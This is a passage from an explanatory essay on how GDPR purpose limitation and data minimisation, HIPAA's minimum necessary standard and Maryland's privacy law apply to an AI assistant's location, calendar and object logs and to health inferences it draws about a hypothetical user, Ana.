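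The Council would also keep the ePrivacy rule on reading data from devices. Cornelißen lists the rule's exceptions to consent, which include services the user has explicitly requested, security and certain audience measurements. Model training isn't among them, so the provider would still need Ana's consent to read her phone's location to train a model. Companies would have to let people refuse with one click and, after a refusal, wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose.

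Parliament may want something different. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps there were still far apart in early October.

### Agents that choose their own steps

Some assistants now carry out tasks that take several steps. *Agent-based artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*, a set of guidelines from February 2026, defines an AI agent as a system that uses language models to achieve a goal. If Ana tells an agent to "sort out Tuesday", it may read her calendar, check the traffic, book a taxi and ask the clinic for a later appointment. Her provider couldn't have listed all those steps when it began collecting her logs. One could therefore argue that purpose limitation is unworkable for agents.

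Scholars made a similar argument about big data before language models became common. Biega and Finck quote Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, who concluded in 2016 that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned" because of technological and social change. Others argued that innovation requires companies to process data without first deciding on a purpose. Reuse can be beneficial. For example, recordings from voice-operated devices can train software to predict a speaker's health. Biega and Finck reject the claim that the principle is obsolete and blame much of the difficulty on weak enforcement and a lack of concrete guidance.

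When an assistant acts as an agent, each task can have its own purpose, so the provider doesn't need to predict every task in advance. If Ana asks for a taxi to a doctor's appointment, her request supplies the purpose, and the agent may use the location and appointment time that the booking requires. It may not search the rest of her calendar to estimate how ill she is or send the taxi company her doctor's name.

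In May, the Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, released its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), which support this approach. Simmons & Simmons' *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026) describes the draft as a warning that many common agent designs fit poorly with established data protection principles.

*Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes revised draft guidelines from August. The draft recommends limiting an agent's credentials to what its task requires and making them quick to revoke. It also separates permission to read data from permission to change, send or delete them. An agent booking Ana's taxi could then read one appointment but not forward her calendar. The guidelines would interpret the Convention 108 treaty without creating new duties, and the committee responsible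 planned to adopt them in November.

Assigning a purpose to each task works well for deciding what an agent may open, but it doesn't justify the original collection. Ana's phone had been recording her location for months before she asked for a taxi, and the provider needed a specified purpose from the first day. "In case an agent finds it useful" would be no more specific than "everyday assistance". The provider could instead keep a log only for named functions that Ana has chosen, and let the agent request her current location when a new task requires it.

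The approach also works badly when the task is vague. Unlike "book a taxi for 13:15", the instruction "look after me" barely limits the agent's use of data. The agent could plausibly read every log Ana has and tell her sister what it found. A sensible rule would require the agent to ask Ana before using health information in a way her instruction didn't clearly include, although frequent questions would make the agent less useful. Whether software can reliably enforce such limits is both a technical and a legal question.

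Regulators have begun to raise this with the companies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU privacy regulator for several global technology firms. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, the Commission said it had spent recent weeks discussing agents, personalised tools and related model training with a number of these firms.

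## Data minimisation applied to each log

Once the provider has named its purposes, it has to work out how little of Ana's data each one needs. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The test applies to each purpose separately, so the same log can have several minimums.

"Adequate" means there must be enough data to serve the purpose. If the assistant had only the name of the city Ana was in, it couldn't tell her when to leave, so collecting her location would be pointless. "Relevant" excludes data unrelated to the purpose, such as the names of other people invited to a meeting. Most disputes are about whether data is "necessary".

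### The necessity test

Under recital 39 of the GDPR, a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means, so it is not enough for the data to be useful. The company therefore has to check whether a less intrusive design would work about as well.

SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, required customers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" so that it could address them by title. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, rejected a complaint about this in 2021. In *Mousse* (C-394/23), the Court of Justice found that the titles were not indispensable to a contract for a train journey, because the company could use a generic greeting. The Court's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) describes such a greeting as a "workable and less intrusive solution".

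The CNIL applied a strict test to location data in March 2023, when it fined the scooter rental company Cityscoot €125,000. Cityscoot recorded the position of each rented scooter every 30 seconds and kept a record of the journeys. It said it needed the data to deal with traffic offences, complaints, thefts and riders who had fallen. According to the CNIL's *Geolocation of rental scooters*, none of these purposes justified so much detail, and the company could have offered an identical service without it.

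The law firm Alerion's *Vehicle tracking* gives more of the reasoning. To deal with a theft, Cityscoot needed only the scooter's last known position. It could learn of an accident from an alert that the scooter had tipped over or a call from the rider. A few customers might want the record to contest a traffic fine, but that didn't justify recording everybody.

Ana's provider records her position half as often as Cityscoot did, but it does so 24 hours a day, even when she is asleep. A half-hour scooter ride produced 60 positions, while Ana's phone produces 1,440 a day.

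DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for technology companies, objected to draft EU guidance, arguing that necessity is not absolute. The word "reasonably" in recital 39 partly supports this, since it means a provider doesn't have to adopt an alternative that barely works. But Article 5(2) requires the provider to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a provider that rejects a less intrusive design needs evidence that the design is worse.

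### Retention and default settings

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e), a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The GDPR doesn't specify a number of days, and lawfully collected data can become unlawful to keep once the purpose has ended. The limit also applies to copies. In *Digi*, the case about the Hungarian internet provider's test database, the Court held that the company could not keep customer records there for longer than it needed to run the tests and correct the errors.

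Article 25 requires companies to build these limits into their products. Under Article 25(1), a company must plan for data protection when it designs a product and while the product is running, though it may take account of cost and the available technology. Under Article 25(2), a product may by default process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to how much data is collected, how extensively it is processed, how long it is stored and who can access it.

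If Ana has turned on only the key finder, her phone should therefore not keep a GPS log. A switch to turn the log off wouldn't be enough, because the log would still be on by default for everyone who never found the switch.

### *Schrems v Meta*

The Court of Justice applied data minimisation to a very large collection of personal data in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21). Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had never mentioned his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile. According to the *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (2024), he still regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people, apparently because Meta had analysed his interests. He alleged that Meta recorded all the data it obtained about him, including data from other companies' websites, and stored them indefinitely.

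In October 2024, the CJEU held in the operative part of *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) that data minimisation prevents a company from using all the personal data it has obtained to target advertisements without limiting how old the data can be or distinguishing between types. National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that Principle of Minimization Limits the Personal Data* (2024) quotes the Court's view that storing users' data indefinitely for advertising is a "disproportionate interference" with their rights. The Court also objected to the indiscriminate use of all the data a platform holds, regardless of how sensitive each item is.

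The Court didn't set a maximum storage period. In his earlier opinion, Rantos had advised that EU courts couldn't impose one because the GDPR contains none. He left it to the national court to decide what was proportionate, but suggested that behavioural data are generally more intrusive than fixed facts such as a person's age. He added that behavioural data gathered passively are normally more intrusive than records of deliberate acts, such as clicking a "Like" button. By that reasoning, Ana's GPS log needs a stronger justification than the calendar entries she typed herself, even though the calendar may contain more explicit information about her health.

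Article 5(1)(c) covers every purpose, although the judgment was about advertising. It would therefore still apply if Ana's provider argued that she asked for its reminders, whereas Schrems hadn't asked for advertisements. An assistant that may search all four logs, back to the day she installed it, to answer any question has no time limit and doesn't distinguish between types of data. PPC Land's *CJEU limits Meta's data use for ads* reports that the Court treated data minimisation as a duty that applies whatever the legal basis, so Ana's consent wouldn't fix this.

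Schrems had also spoken about being gay at a public panel discussion in Vienna. The Court held that this statement did not authorise Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation for advertising. Likewise, if Ana talked about her treatment on a podcast, that would not give her provider the right to analyse her clinic visits in order to sell her things.

### Reducing the GPS log

A provider can minimise a log by storing fewer fields, recording them less precisely, recording them less often, deleting them sooner, or giving fewer people and companies access. The table applies all five measures to Ana's logs, assuming she has asked only for departure reminders and a key finder.

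| Log | Fields | Precision | Frequency | Retention | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Time and position | About 100 metres | Only before appointments | Until she arrives | Her phone, and a route service if needed |
| Wi-Fi | Position only, no network names | Building | Only when GPS is weak | Until the phone has a position | Her phone, and a location service if needed |
| Calendar | Start time and address | Exact | When an entry is new or changes | Until the appointment starts | Her phone |
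| Object | Object, place and time last seen | Room or shelf | When the object moves | Until the next sighting | Ana, and others at home for shared objects |

Thirty days of minute-by-minute tracking produce 43,200 GPS fixes. Suppose Ana has 13 appointments in that period. If her phone records her position only in the two hours before each appointment, it stores 13 × 120 = 1,560 fixes, or 3.6% as many.

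That is a large reduction, but it does little to hide the clinic visits. If the trip there takes half an hour, both logs contain the same 60 fixes from her two journeys. These make up 0.14% of the full log and 3.8% of the smaller one, so they would be easier to find in the smaller log. The smaller log leaves out the two hours she spends inside the building, but a track that ends at the entrance just before 14:00 every second Tuesday shows nearly as much, especially when combined with her calendar.

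Deleting the fixes when she arrives makes much more difference. The provider then never holds more than 120 fixes and usually holds none. Nobody can count the days between her visits, because the record of one visit is deleted before the next begins. Someone who gained access during a journey could still see where she was going.

The phone could also record less often, such as once every ten minutes. That would give 12 fixes per appointment and 156 in the thirty days, or about 0.4% of the full log. No useful information is lost while Ana is at home. If she is out, her last recorded position may be ten minutes old, so the phone might need to check more often as the time to leave approaches.

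A recorded location can also be too coarse for its purpose. At a walking speed of 5 kilometres an hour, an error of 100 metres adds or removes about 72 seconds, which is acceptable for a reminder. Google coarsens locations in its Gemini record to an area of at least 3 square kilometres, which is too large. If the area is a circle and Ana is at its edge, the assistant could misjudge her walk by nearly 12 minutes. That area would be precise enough for a weather forecast.

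Suppose Ana also wants to look up where she has been. The provider could then no longer delete everything on arrival. It could store visits instead of location fixes, which at six visits a day would produce 180 entries in thirty days. But a single entry reading "oncology clinic, 14:00 to 16:00" reveals more than 120 pairs of coordinates, at least to a casual reader. For this function, limiting who can read the history would protect her better than reducing the number of entries. The provider could, for example, encrypt the history so that only Ana's devices can read it.

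### Wi-Fi scans and calendar entries

Ana's phone makes 8,640 Wi-Fi scans in thirty days. Restricting them to the two hours before each appointment leaves 312, again 3.6%. The provider could also drop the network names, since software can find a position from the access points' hardware addresses alone. This would remove "Oncology Guest" from the log, but anyone with the log could still use the addresses to find the clinic. The scan is needed only to find a position, so the phone should discard the whole scan once it has one.

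For some functions, the phone doesn't need to store a position. If the key finder uses only whether Ana is at home, her phone can check for her home network and store a yes or no.

The calendar is harder to reduce because the most revealing words are often the ones Ana wants to see. Scheduling a departure reminder requires the time and address of her appointment, but not its title, notes or guest list. A reminder that mentions Dr Weiss is more helpful than "Leave now for your 14:00 appointment", but the provider doesn't need a copy of the name. Ana's phone can add the title from the calendar already stored on it when it shows the reminder.

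The number of entries matters more than their precision, because a coarser time or address would make the reminder useless. If Ana has had 13 appointments every thirty days for five years, her calendar contains about 790, but the reminder service needs only the next one or two. A provider that copies the entire calendar to its servers when she connects it would struggle to explain how the past appointments help remind her of the next one.

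Ana can keep entries such as "Dr Weiss 14:00" in her own calendar for as long as she likes, because the household exemption covers her. Data minimisation limits what the provider copies and what it does with that copy.

### Twenty objects or their full history

Suppose the sensors record the position of each of Ana's 20 objects ten times a day. After 30 days, a full history contains 6,000 entries. Ana only needs to know where her keys were last seen to find them, so the assistant can replace the old position each time it records a new one. The log then always has 20 entries, or about 0.3% of the full history. The CNIL's reasoning about stolen scooters supports this design.

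Here the smaller log reveals less, because twenty current positions can't show how often Ana opened her pill box after each clinic visit. They do show when someone last moved it, but the provider could store "today" or "yesterday" instead of the exact time. The provider could also leave out events such as "opened", because finding a box doesn't require knowing whether anyone has opened it.

However, anyone who reads the 20 entries every hour can rebuild the overwritten history by saving each version, and the provider's own backups might do this by accident. Overwriting reduces the data kept only if the provider also limits access to the log and deletes old backups.

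A feature that warns Ana about missed doses would need more data than the key finder. It would have to compare today's openings with her schedule, and perhaps keep a week of openings so she could check whether she had taken Sunday's tablets. It wouldn't need the history of her keys, her glasses or the other 17 objects.

### HIPAA's minimum necessary standard

If a hospital provides the assistant, HIPAA's minimum necessary standard applies instead of the GDPR's rule. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that covered entities must take reasonable steps to use, disclose and request only the information the purpose requires. A hospital must identify which staff need which kinds of information for their jobs. Its appointments desk may need to know that Ana is running late, but not where she has been all month. The hospital can use a standard protocol for routine disclosures but must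 review unusual ones individually.

The standard has six exceptions:

- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or requests by one
- disclosures to the person whom the information concerns
- uses and disclosures that the person has authorised
- uses and disclosures needed to comply with HIPAA's administrative rules
- disclosures to HHS for enforcement
- uses and disclosures that another law requires

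The exception for treatment is reasonable, since a doctor who sees only part of a medical record may miss an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. It suits sensor logs less well. If Dr Weiss needed thirty days of Ana's movements to treat her and asked another hospital for them, the minimum necessary standard wouldn't require either side to consider whether a summary would be enough.

The standard also leaves a gap in collection, because it does not cover how often the hospital's app records Ana's position. NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises HHS on health information, describes the standard as covering the use and disclosure of health information and requests to other organisations that HIPAA binds. Under the GDPR, the hospital would have to justify recording her position every minute.

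### Maryland's stricter rule

In most American states with a general privacy law, how much data a business may collect depends on the purposes it discloses. JD Supra's *Maryland’s New Approach to Data Minimization Creates Unique Compliance Issues* calls this standard relatively permissive, because a business can collect more data by disclosing more purposes. Maryland's privacy law instead bases the limit on what the customer has asked for. Byte Back's *Maryland Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2024) explains that Maryland adapted this idea from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill that never became law.

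Maryland has one test for ordinary personal data and a stricter one for sensitive data. Manatt's *Now in Effect* quotes the ordinary test, which limits collection to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer requested. For sensitive data, collection and other processing must be "strictly necessary" for such a product or service. Health data and precise location are sensitive, according to MS Law Group's *Maryland's MODPA*. The stricter test would therefore apply to all 43,200 of Ana's location fixes if they are precise enough, while the ordinary test would normally apply to the position of her keys.

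Under the stricter test, a company can't process sensitive data that it doesn't strictly need for the requested product, "irrespective of consumer consent", according to Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance*. In Maryland, Ana's provider therefore couldn't use her clinic journeys to train a general model just because she had ticked a consent box.

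| | GDPR | HIPAA | Maryland, for sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rule limit? | All processing, including collection and storage | Uses, disclosures and requests | Collection and other processing |
| How much may the organisation process? | What is necessary for its stated purpose | The minimum necessary for the purpose, with reasonable efforts | What is strictly necessary for the product requested |
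| Can the person's agreement remove the limit? | No | Yes, by authorising the use or disclosure | No |

Most people who click "Allow" haven't thought about model training nearly as carefully as Ana may have, and a limit they can remove with one click gives them little protection. Maryland's rule can still be criticised as paternalistic, because Ana may understand model training and want to contribute.

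A company may also be able to avoid the rule by describing its product as "an assistant that remembers your whole life" and arguing that a permanent log is strictly necessary to provide it. The word "specific" in the statute and the requirement that the consumer requested the product both count against this argument. If Ana asked only for departure reminders, the company's advertising shouldn't change what data the reminders require. But if she asked for a permanent diary of her movements, Maryland's rule would allow the provider to keep one.

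### Whether personalisation and safety need long histories

The usual argument for keeping everything is that assistants improve as they learn about their users. One week of data can't show that Ana walks slowly in winter. Some safety features would need even longer records, because certain changes are gradual. In Chen and colleagues' study of older drivers, for example, the effect of mild cognitive impairment emerged over 40 months.

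Research on other personalised systems suggests that the benefit of additional data usually shrinks as more is collected. Biega and Finck cite a 2008 study by Krause and Horvitz in which collecting more information about users brought progressively smaller improvements in personalised search. Later studies found a similar pattern in machine translation, image recognition and recommendations. In simulations, recommendation systems have also worked well using only recent data.

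Ana's walking speed shows why the benefit shrinks. Suppose her walk to the station varies by about 3 minutes from one trip to the next. If the assistant averages *n* trips, the typical error in its estimate of her usual time is 3 ÷ √*n* minutes, which is 1 minute after 9 trips, 30 seconds after 36 and 15 seconds after 144. With 13 trips every thirty days, she would reach 9 in three weeks and 144 in eleven months. More than ten months of extra tracking would reduce the typical error by 45 seconds.

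The assistant doesn't have to keep the trips either. It can update the average after each one:

new average = old average + (latest trip − old average) ÷ *n*

This needs only two stored numbers, the average and the count. Neither contains a date or a place.

Old data can make the assistant less accurate. Suppose treatment adds 10 minutes to Ana's walk. After 144 earlier trips, the first slow one raises the average by only about 4 seconds, so her reminders will come too late for a long time. After 8 earlier trips, it raises the average by 67 seconds. An assistant that deletes old trips therefore adapts to her illness faster, without needing any information about it.

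Biega and Finck describe a method by Shanmugam and colleagues that predicts how a system's performance will improve with more data and uses the prediction to decide when returns have diminished enough to stop collecting. Ana's provider could measure how early or late its reminders were with one week of data, two weeks and so on, then stop once the predicted improvement from another week fell below a level it had set in advance. This would give "necessary" a meaning that a regulator could check, because a provider that wanted to keep 18 months of data would have to show what the eighteenth month improved.

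The method has several limits, some of which Biega and Finck point out. A small average loss of accuracy can hide larger losses for particular people or demographic groups. Three weeks of data may be enough for someone with a regular commute, but a person whose energy rises and falls with chemotherapy may need much more. If the provider stops collecting data at the point that suits the average user, people who are ill could get the worst reminders. Deleting sensitive details such as ethnicity or disability also makes it harder to check whether a system works equally well for everyone. Some algorithms also work better than others with less data, so a company with better software might be able to meet a strict limit that would ruin a competitor's product.

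Much of the evidence also comes from search and recommendations, where an error usually means an irrelevant result. Some of the techniques don't transfer to an assistant. Biega and colleagues found that systems could still personalise search results reasonably well after randomly shuffling queries among users' profiles, but Ana needs reminders for her own appointments. A performance curve doesn't measure harm to privacy either. The last 60 location fixes that a provider keeps could be the ones that show her route to the clinic. Somebody still has to decide how many seconds of accuracy justify another month of tracking.

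Many safety features don't need a history. If Ana falls, the phone needs a motion sensor to detect it and her current position to send help, much as Cityscoot needed only an alert from the scooter. Detecting a slow decline over several years does justify a long record, but only for people who have chosen that feature, and the record needn't consist of raw fixes. The measures that distinguished the impaired drivers were trips, distance and variety of destinations. Monthly figures for these would come to 120 numbers over 40 months, compared with about 1.7 million fixes from Ana's phone. A provider would have to test whether the monthly figures detect decline as well as the full log before it could claim to need the log.

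## How the duties apply to inferred health information

A provider can delete Ana's location fixes as soon as she reaches the clinic and still keep what its assistant inferred from them. A saved note such as "Ana is probably having chemotherapy" reveals more than the 3,120 fixes from a year of visits, and once the fixes are gone, nobody can check whether the note was right. Purpose limitation and data minimisation therefore have to apply to conclusions as well as logs. Their requirements depend on whether a conclusion is merely possible, or the assistant has drawn it, saved it or acted on it.

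### From a possible inference to a disclosure

| Stage | Ana's case | Purpose limitation | Data minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log that could reveal illness | 26 clinic visits that nobody has interpreted | Use the log only for the functions she chose | Keep too little to show a fortnightly pattern |
| Inference made in passing | The assistant works out her treatment days while moving a run | Draw it only if her request needs it | Draw the narrowest useful conclusion, then discard it |
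| Inference saved to memory | "Ana is probably having chemotherapy" | Save it only for a named function she has accepted | Save a practical instruction with an end date, not a diagnosis |
| Inference acted on or disclosed | The assistant declines a dinner invitation for her | Do only what she asked | Leave out the reason |

Under *Lindenapotheke*, Ana's log can count as health data before anyone interprets it, so the provider can't wait for an inference before complying with Article 9.

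Suppose Ana asks the assistant to move her weekly run to a day when she will have more energy. To do this well, the assistant has to infer that she stays at home for three days after each Tuesday visit, and her request gives it a purpose for doing so. It can avoid scheduling the run from Wednesday to Friday without concluding that she has cancer. If she only asks when to leave for Dr Weiss, the assistant needs an address and has no reason to infer why she is going.

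Even a conclusion that lasts a second needs an Article 9 exception if it concerns her health. Colorado has a rule for short-lived conclusions. According to IAPP's *Privacy by proxy*, companies there must delete "sensitive data inferences", such as someone's religion deduced from GPS data, within hours unless an exception applies.

It is hard to prove that a language model drew a conclusion it never put into words. A workable rule would be to apply the duties once the system expresses the conclusion in any text or label, including working notes that Ana never sees. These notes can easily outlast the request, because companies keep records of their agents' actions to investigate mistakes. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts who called this a paradox of traceability, because a medical agent must be open to audit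 but the audit trail may contain intimate patient information. They suggest retention rules that separate routine interactions from evidence a regulator might need. In Ana's case, the provider could record that the assistant changed a calendar entry without recording its explanation.

If an assistant saves its inference that Ana is having chemotherapy, that information becomes available for unrelated requests. A note meant to help schedule exercise could appear when she asks for a recipe or shares her screen at work. The provider therefore needs a separate purpose for saving the note, and an end date. A note saying "No runs from Wednesday to Friday until June" would be just as useful for scheduling and would reveal much less.

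When the assistant acts on a user's behalf, it may tell other people what it has inferred about the user's health. If Ana asks it to decline a dinner invitation, the message "Ana can't come on Thursday" is enough. Adding "because of her treatment" would disclose an illness without serving any purpose she gave.

### Whether an inference is personal data

The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, but Ana never supplied the note about chemotherapy. Two judgments under the directive that preceded the GDPR help to decide whether the note counts as her personal data.

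In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the "minute", an internal document in which a case officer recorded an applicant's details and analysed how the law applied to them. The CJEU held that the details were personal data but the legal analysis in itself was not. It reasoned that applicants could check facts such as their date of birth and have them corrected, but couldn't do this with a legal analysis. In the Court's view, giving them the analysis would have helped them access government documents rather than protect their privacy.

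The CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) supports the opposite conclusion. Nowak, a trainee accountant, had asked for his script from an examination he had failed. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It said that personal data includes opinions and assessments linked to a particular person by their content, purpose or effect.

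The note about Ana is much closer to the examiner's comments. It describes her health, the assistant saved it to tailor its help to her, and it could affect how others treat her. Under *YS*, a provider might still be able to withhold some of the reasoning behind the note, such as the rule that "fortnightly visits to an oncologist suggest chemotherapy", because that rule isn't about anyone in particular. But the Court treated personal facts within the legal analysis as personal data, so the provider couldn't withhold the dates of Ana's visits just because they appeared in an explanation.

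California's law leads to a similar result. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, state Attorney General Rob Bonta and Deputy Attorney General Susan Duncan Lee (2022) concluded that consumers' right to know what a business holds about them can cover inferences the business generated itself. The right applies if the business drew the inference from a kind of information listed in the law, such as location, and used the inference to create a profile of the consumer. The opinion doesn't bind courts.

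The condition about profiles excludes some temporary inferences. Bonta and Lee give the example of a business that works out a customer's nine-digit zip code to make a delivery and then deletes it. Similarly, if the assistant moved Ana's run and kept nothing, it would probably have no inference to disclose. If it saved the inference to shape later suggestions, she could ask to see it.

### Which rights reach an inference

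**Notice.** *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, a 2019 law review article by Wachter and Mittelstadt, identifies a gap in the GDPR's notice rules. Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person, and Article 14 applies when it obtains the data elsewhere. A company that infers data itself is doing neither, so on their reading it never has to tell the person about the inference. The gap is narrower for health data, because explicit consent must be informed. Ana's provider would have to explain that it infers health information, but it might not have to tell her when it infers that she has cancer.

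**Access.** Under Article 15, Ana can ask for a copy of her personal data, including inferences. In *YS*, the Court accepted a full summary under the old directive, but the GDPR expressly requires a copy. The copy must not adversely affect other people's rights, and companies may invoke trade secrets. *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI* (Häuselmann, 2024) describes this as one of the most pressing problems because people can't correct or erase an inference they aren't allowed to see.

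Bonta and Lee distinguish a company's algorithm, which may be a trade secret, from its result for one person, which the company must normally disclose. A business that claims the result is secret has to prove it, and "Ana is probably having chemotherapy" seems unlikely to qualify. In a 2025 case about credit scoring (C-203/22), the CJEU required a company claiming secrecy to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

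**Correction.** If Ana is only driving her father to treatment, the note is false and she can have it corrected under Article 16. In *Nowak*, the CJEU gave the similar example of an examination body mistakenly attributing one candidate's answers to another. But to explain the mistake, Ana might have to tell the provider that her father has cancer.

The right to correction works less well for predictions. A note that Ana has "a 17% chance of depression" isn't necessarily wrong if she turns out to be healthy. Some scholars think the right shouldn't cover inferences that nobody can verify. Wachter and Mittelstadt recount that the Article 29 Working Party took a broader view and said a patient could add information to a profile predicting heart disease. On that view, Ana could add that she stayed at home because of a sprained ankle, but the provider might not have to change its estimate. Häuselmann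 would amend the right to correction.

Under Article 17, Ana can have the note erased if the provider no longer needs it, or if she withdraws her consent and there is no other legal ground for keeping it. The provider will usually rely on her explicit consent, so withdrawing it should normally be enough. But the assistant could later draw the same conclusion from the same logs. An instruction never to infer that Ana has cancer would itself record what she wants to hide. A general setting that turns off health inferences would be safer, especially if those inferences were off for everyone by default.

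California's right to deletion may not cover the note. Bonta and Lee included inferences in the right to know because it covers information collected "about" a consumer, not just "from" one. They say the right to deletion covers information a business collects "from" consumers, so a company could use their reasoning to argue that Ana has no right to have the note deleted. Panelists quoted by StateScoop complained that inferences often fall outside deletion rights in state privacy laws.

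**Portability.** The GDPR also lets people transfer data they gave one company to another. Lexgo's *Data portability* explains that this includes location data an app collected from someone's activity, but not inferred data such as the outcome of a health assessment. So Ana could transfer her GPS log but not the note. She could still get a copy of the note through her right of access, and a competitor's assistant could make the same inference from the transferred log.

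### The debate over regulating inference

These rights are useful only if Ana suspects that an inference exists and pursues it. According to the commentary *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, the law review article *Brokering Safety* argues that such rights give individuals a task that the data broker system makes impossible. Ana's task is easier because an assistant has one provider and perhaps a page listing its memories, but she still has to remember to check.

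Wachter and Mittelstadt would put more of the burden on companies. Their argument has three premises:

1. Companies draw inferences that can invade privacy, damage reputations or influence important decisions, and people often can't predict or refute them.
2. EU data protection law mainly controls the data that go into an analysis. The Court has left people to challenge the resulting evaluation under other laws.
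3. Purpose limitation and data minimisation don't fill this gap, because companies define their own purposes and both principles seem to apply only to input data.

Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that people need a "right to reasonable inferences". An inference would be high-risk if it threatened someone's privacy or reputation, or if it was hard to verify and used for an important decision. Before drawing high-risk inferences at scale, a company would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant to its purpose, and that its data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences.

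A depression detector based on GPS data would probably fail the reliability test. The inference about Ana's chemotherapy might pass, but her provider would struggle to explain why a journey planner needs that information.

The second and third premises are weaker for health than they were in 2019. The Court has since applied Article 9 to health information that someone could deduce, whether or not the deduction is correct, and data minimisation and purpose limitation both apply to any inference that counts as personal data. A harder problem is that the proposal suits a lender with one scoring model better than an assistant that may draw thousands of unplanned inferences. To test whether its health inferences were reliable, the assistant's provider might have to collect users' real diagnoses. It could avoid this by not saving any health inference it hadn't justified, which would keep much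 of the proposal's benefit.

Solove is more pessimistic about the existing model. He argues that meaningful consent requires people to know what they are disclosing, but AI can derive facts that no privacy notice mentioned, sometimes in ways that surprise even experts. Agreeing to share one's location is not meaningful consent to revealing an illness. He also renews his objection to lists of sensitive data. Because AI can combine ordinary data into sensitive facts in ever more ways, deciding what belongs on a list becomes nearly impossible. He cites studies that used Facebook activity to infer drug use, with 65% accuracy, and women's likelihood of postpartum depression. In his October 2026 essay he sees no easy solution, whether or not a law recognises inferences.

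The best answer to Solove is to attach both consent and the sensitive category to the inference itself. Washington's Act does this by requiring consent for many health inferences, and a provider can recognise a saved note about chemotherapy as health information without predicting everything a GPS log could reveal. Purpose limitation doesn't depend on Ana's foresight either. If the provider collected her location for reminders, it can't use an inferred illness for advertising just because nobody anticipated the inference. Solove's argument remains strong for logs that nobody has interpreted, and for consent requests so broad that people agree without understanding them.

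Another view is that the law should regulate what companies do with inferences, targeting misuse and harm. The argument is that an inference nobody sees or uses hurts no one, that a language model can hardly read a calendar without drawing inferences, and that regulators can observe an advertisement or a refused loan more easily than a model's internal calculations. The International Center for Law & Economics takes a related position in a brief on what AI models memorise. It argues that existing law generally imposes liability for disclosing, misusing or failing to safeguard information, and that an inference doesn't by itself show that data has leaked.

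This approach would let the assistant move Ana's run without a legal dispute about what it briefly inferred. The approach is much less convincing once the assistant saves its conclusion. A thief could steal the note, or a relative could read it, before the provider misused anything, and no penalty would make the illness secret again. Misuse is also hard to detect. Bonta and Lee point out that consumers may never learn that an automated decision has excluded them from an offer.

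IAPP's *A regulatory roadmap to AI and privacy* supports laws based on harm and risk but asks whether AI companies or a government agency should identify the harms. It warns that acting too early could discourage innovation and that acting only after release could fail to prevent severe harm.

Some writers would intervene earlier still, by regulating the ability to infer. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* proposes governing this ability and requiring enforceable impact assessments. The legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman has suggested closer scrutiny of mergers that give companies more computing power, according to a review in Jotwell. These ideas could restrain a company that builds profiles of millions of people, but they fit an assistant less well because the abilities it uses to understand Ana's calendar also let it infer why she sees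 Dr Weiss.

### Recognising a health inference in order to block it

If the provider bars its assistant from ever saving health inferences, software has to check whether each proposed note concerns health. That check processes health data, and the result "blocked: health" is also information about Ana. Article 9(2) contains no general exception for protective filters, so a strict reading could forbid a measure that serves the law's aim.

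The provider could ask for explicit consent to the filter, but people who refused would lose the protection. As with clinic visits, a better design would run the filter on Ana's phone and keep neither the rejected note nor a record of the rejection.

The assistant's memory could also accept only a fixed list of facts, such as preferred transport and usual walking speed, so that it would not need to recognise health information at all. It would reject both "having chemotherapy" and "likes French films" because neither is on the list. This would make the memory less useful, and some permitted facts, such as a sudden drop in walking speed, could still hint at illness. Even so, a list of permitted facts is easier to defend than a filter that has to detect every sign of disease.

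The CJEU (2019) dealt with a related problem for search engines, which can't review every page before listing it. It held that the prohibition on processing special category data applies to them, but through checks they make after someone asks them to remove a link. The comparison would only weakly support an argument that Ana's provider should likewise have to act only when she complains, because a search engine finds pages that other people published, whereas the provider designed the memory and decides what goes into it.

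### Looking for a medical emergency

An assistant could detect that Ana hasn't moved since last night, has missed an appointment and hasn't opened her pill box. If she is unconscious, the vital-interests exception covers the call for help. But to know that her behaviour was unusual, the assistant would have had to monitor her routine for weeks while she was well and able to give or refuse consent. The exception doesn't cover that monitoring, which could therefore be unlawful even though the call for help is allowed.

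The assistant could ask Ana in advance for explicit consent to emergency detection, limited to signals such as a fall or a long period without movement. But people rarely plan for emergencies, so those who need the feature most may never turn it on. Monitoring everyone by default would reach them, but it would also cause more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 healthy users each day, each of the 100 false alarms could create a false health record or send a stranger to someone's door.

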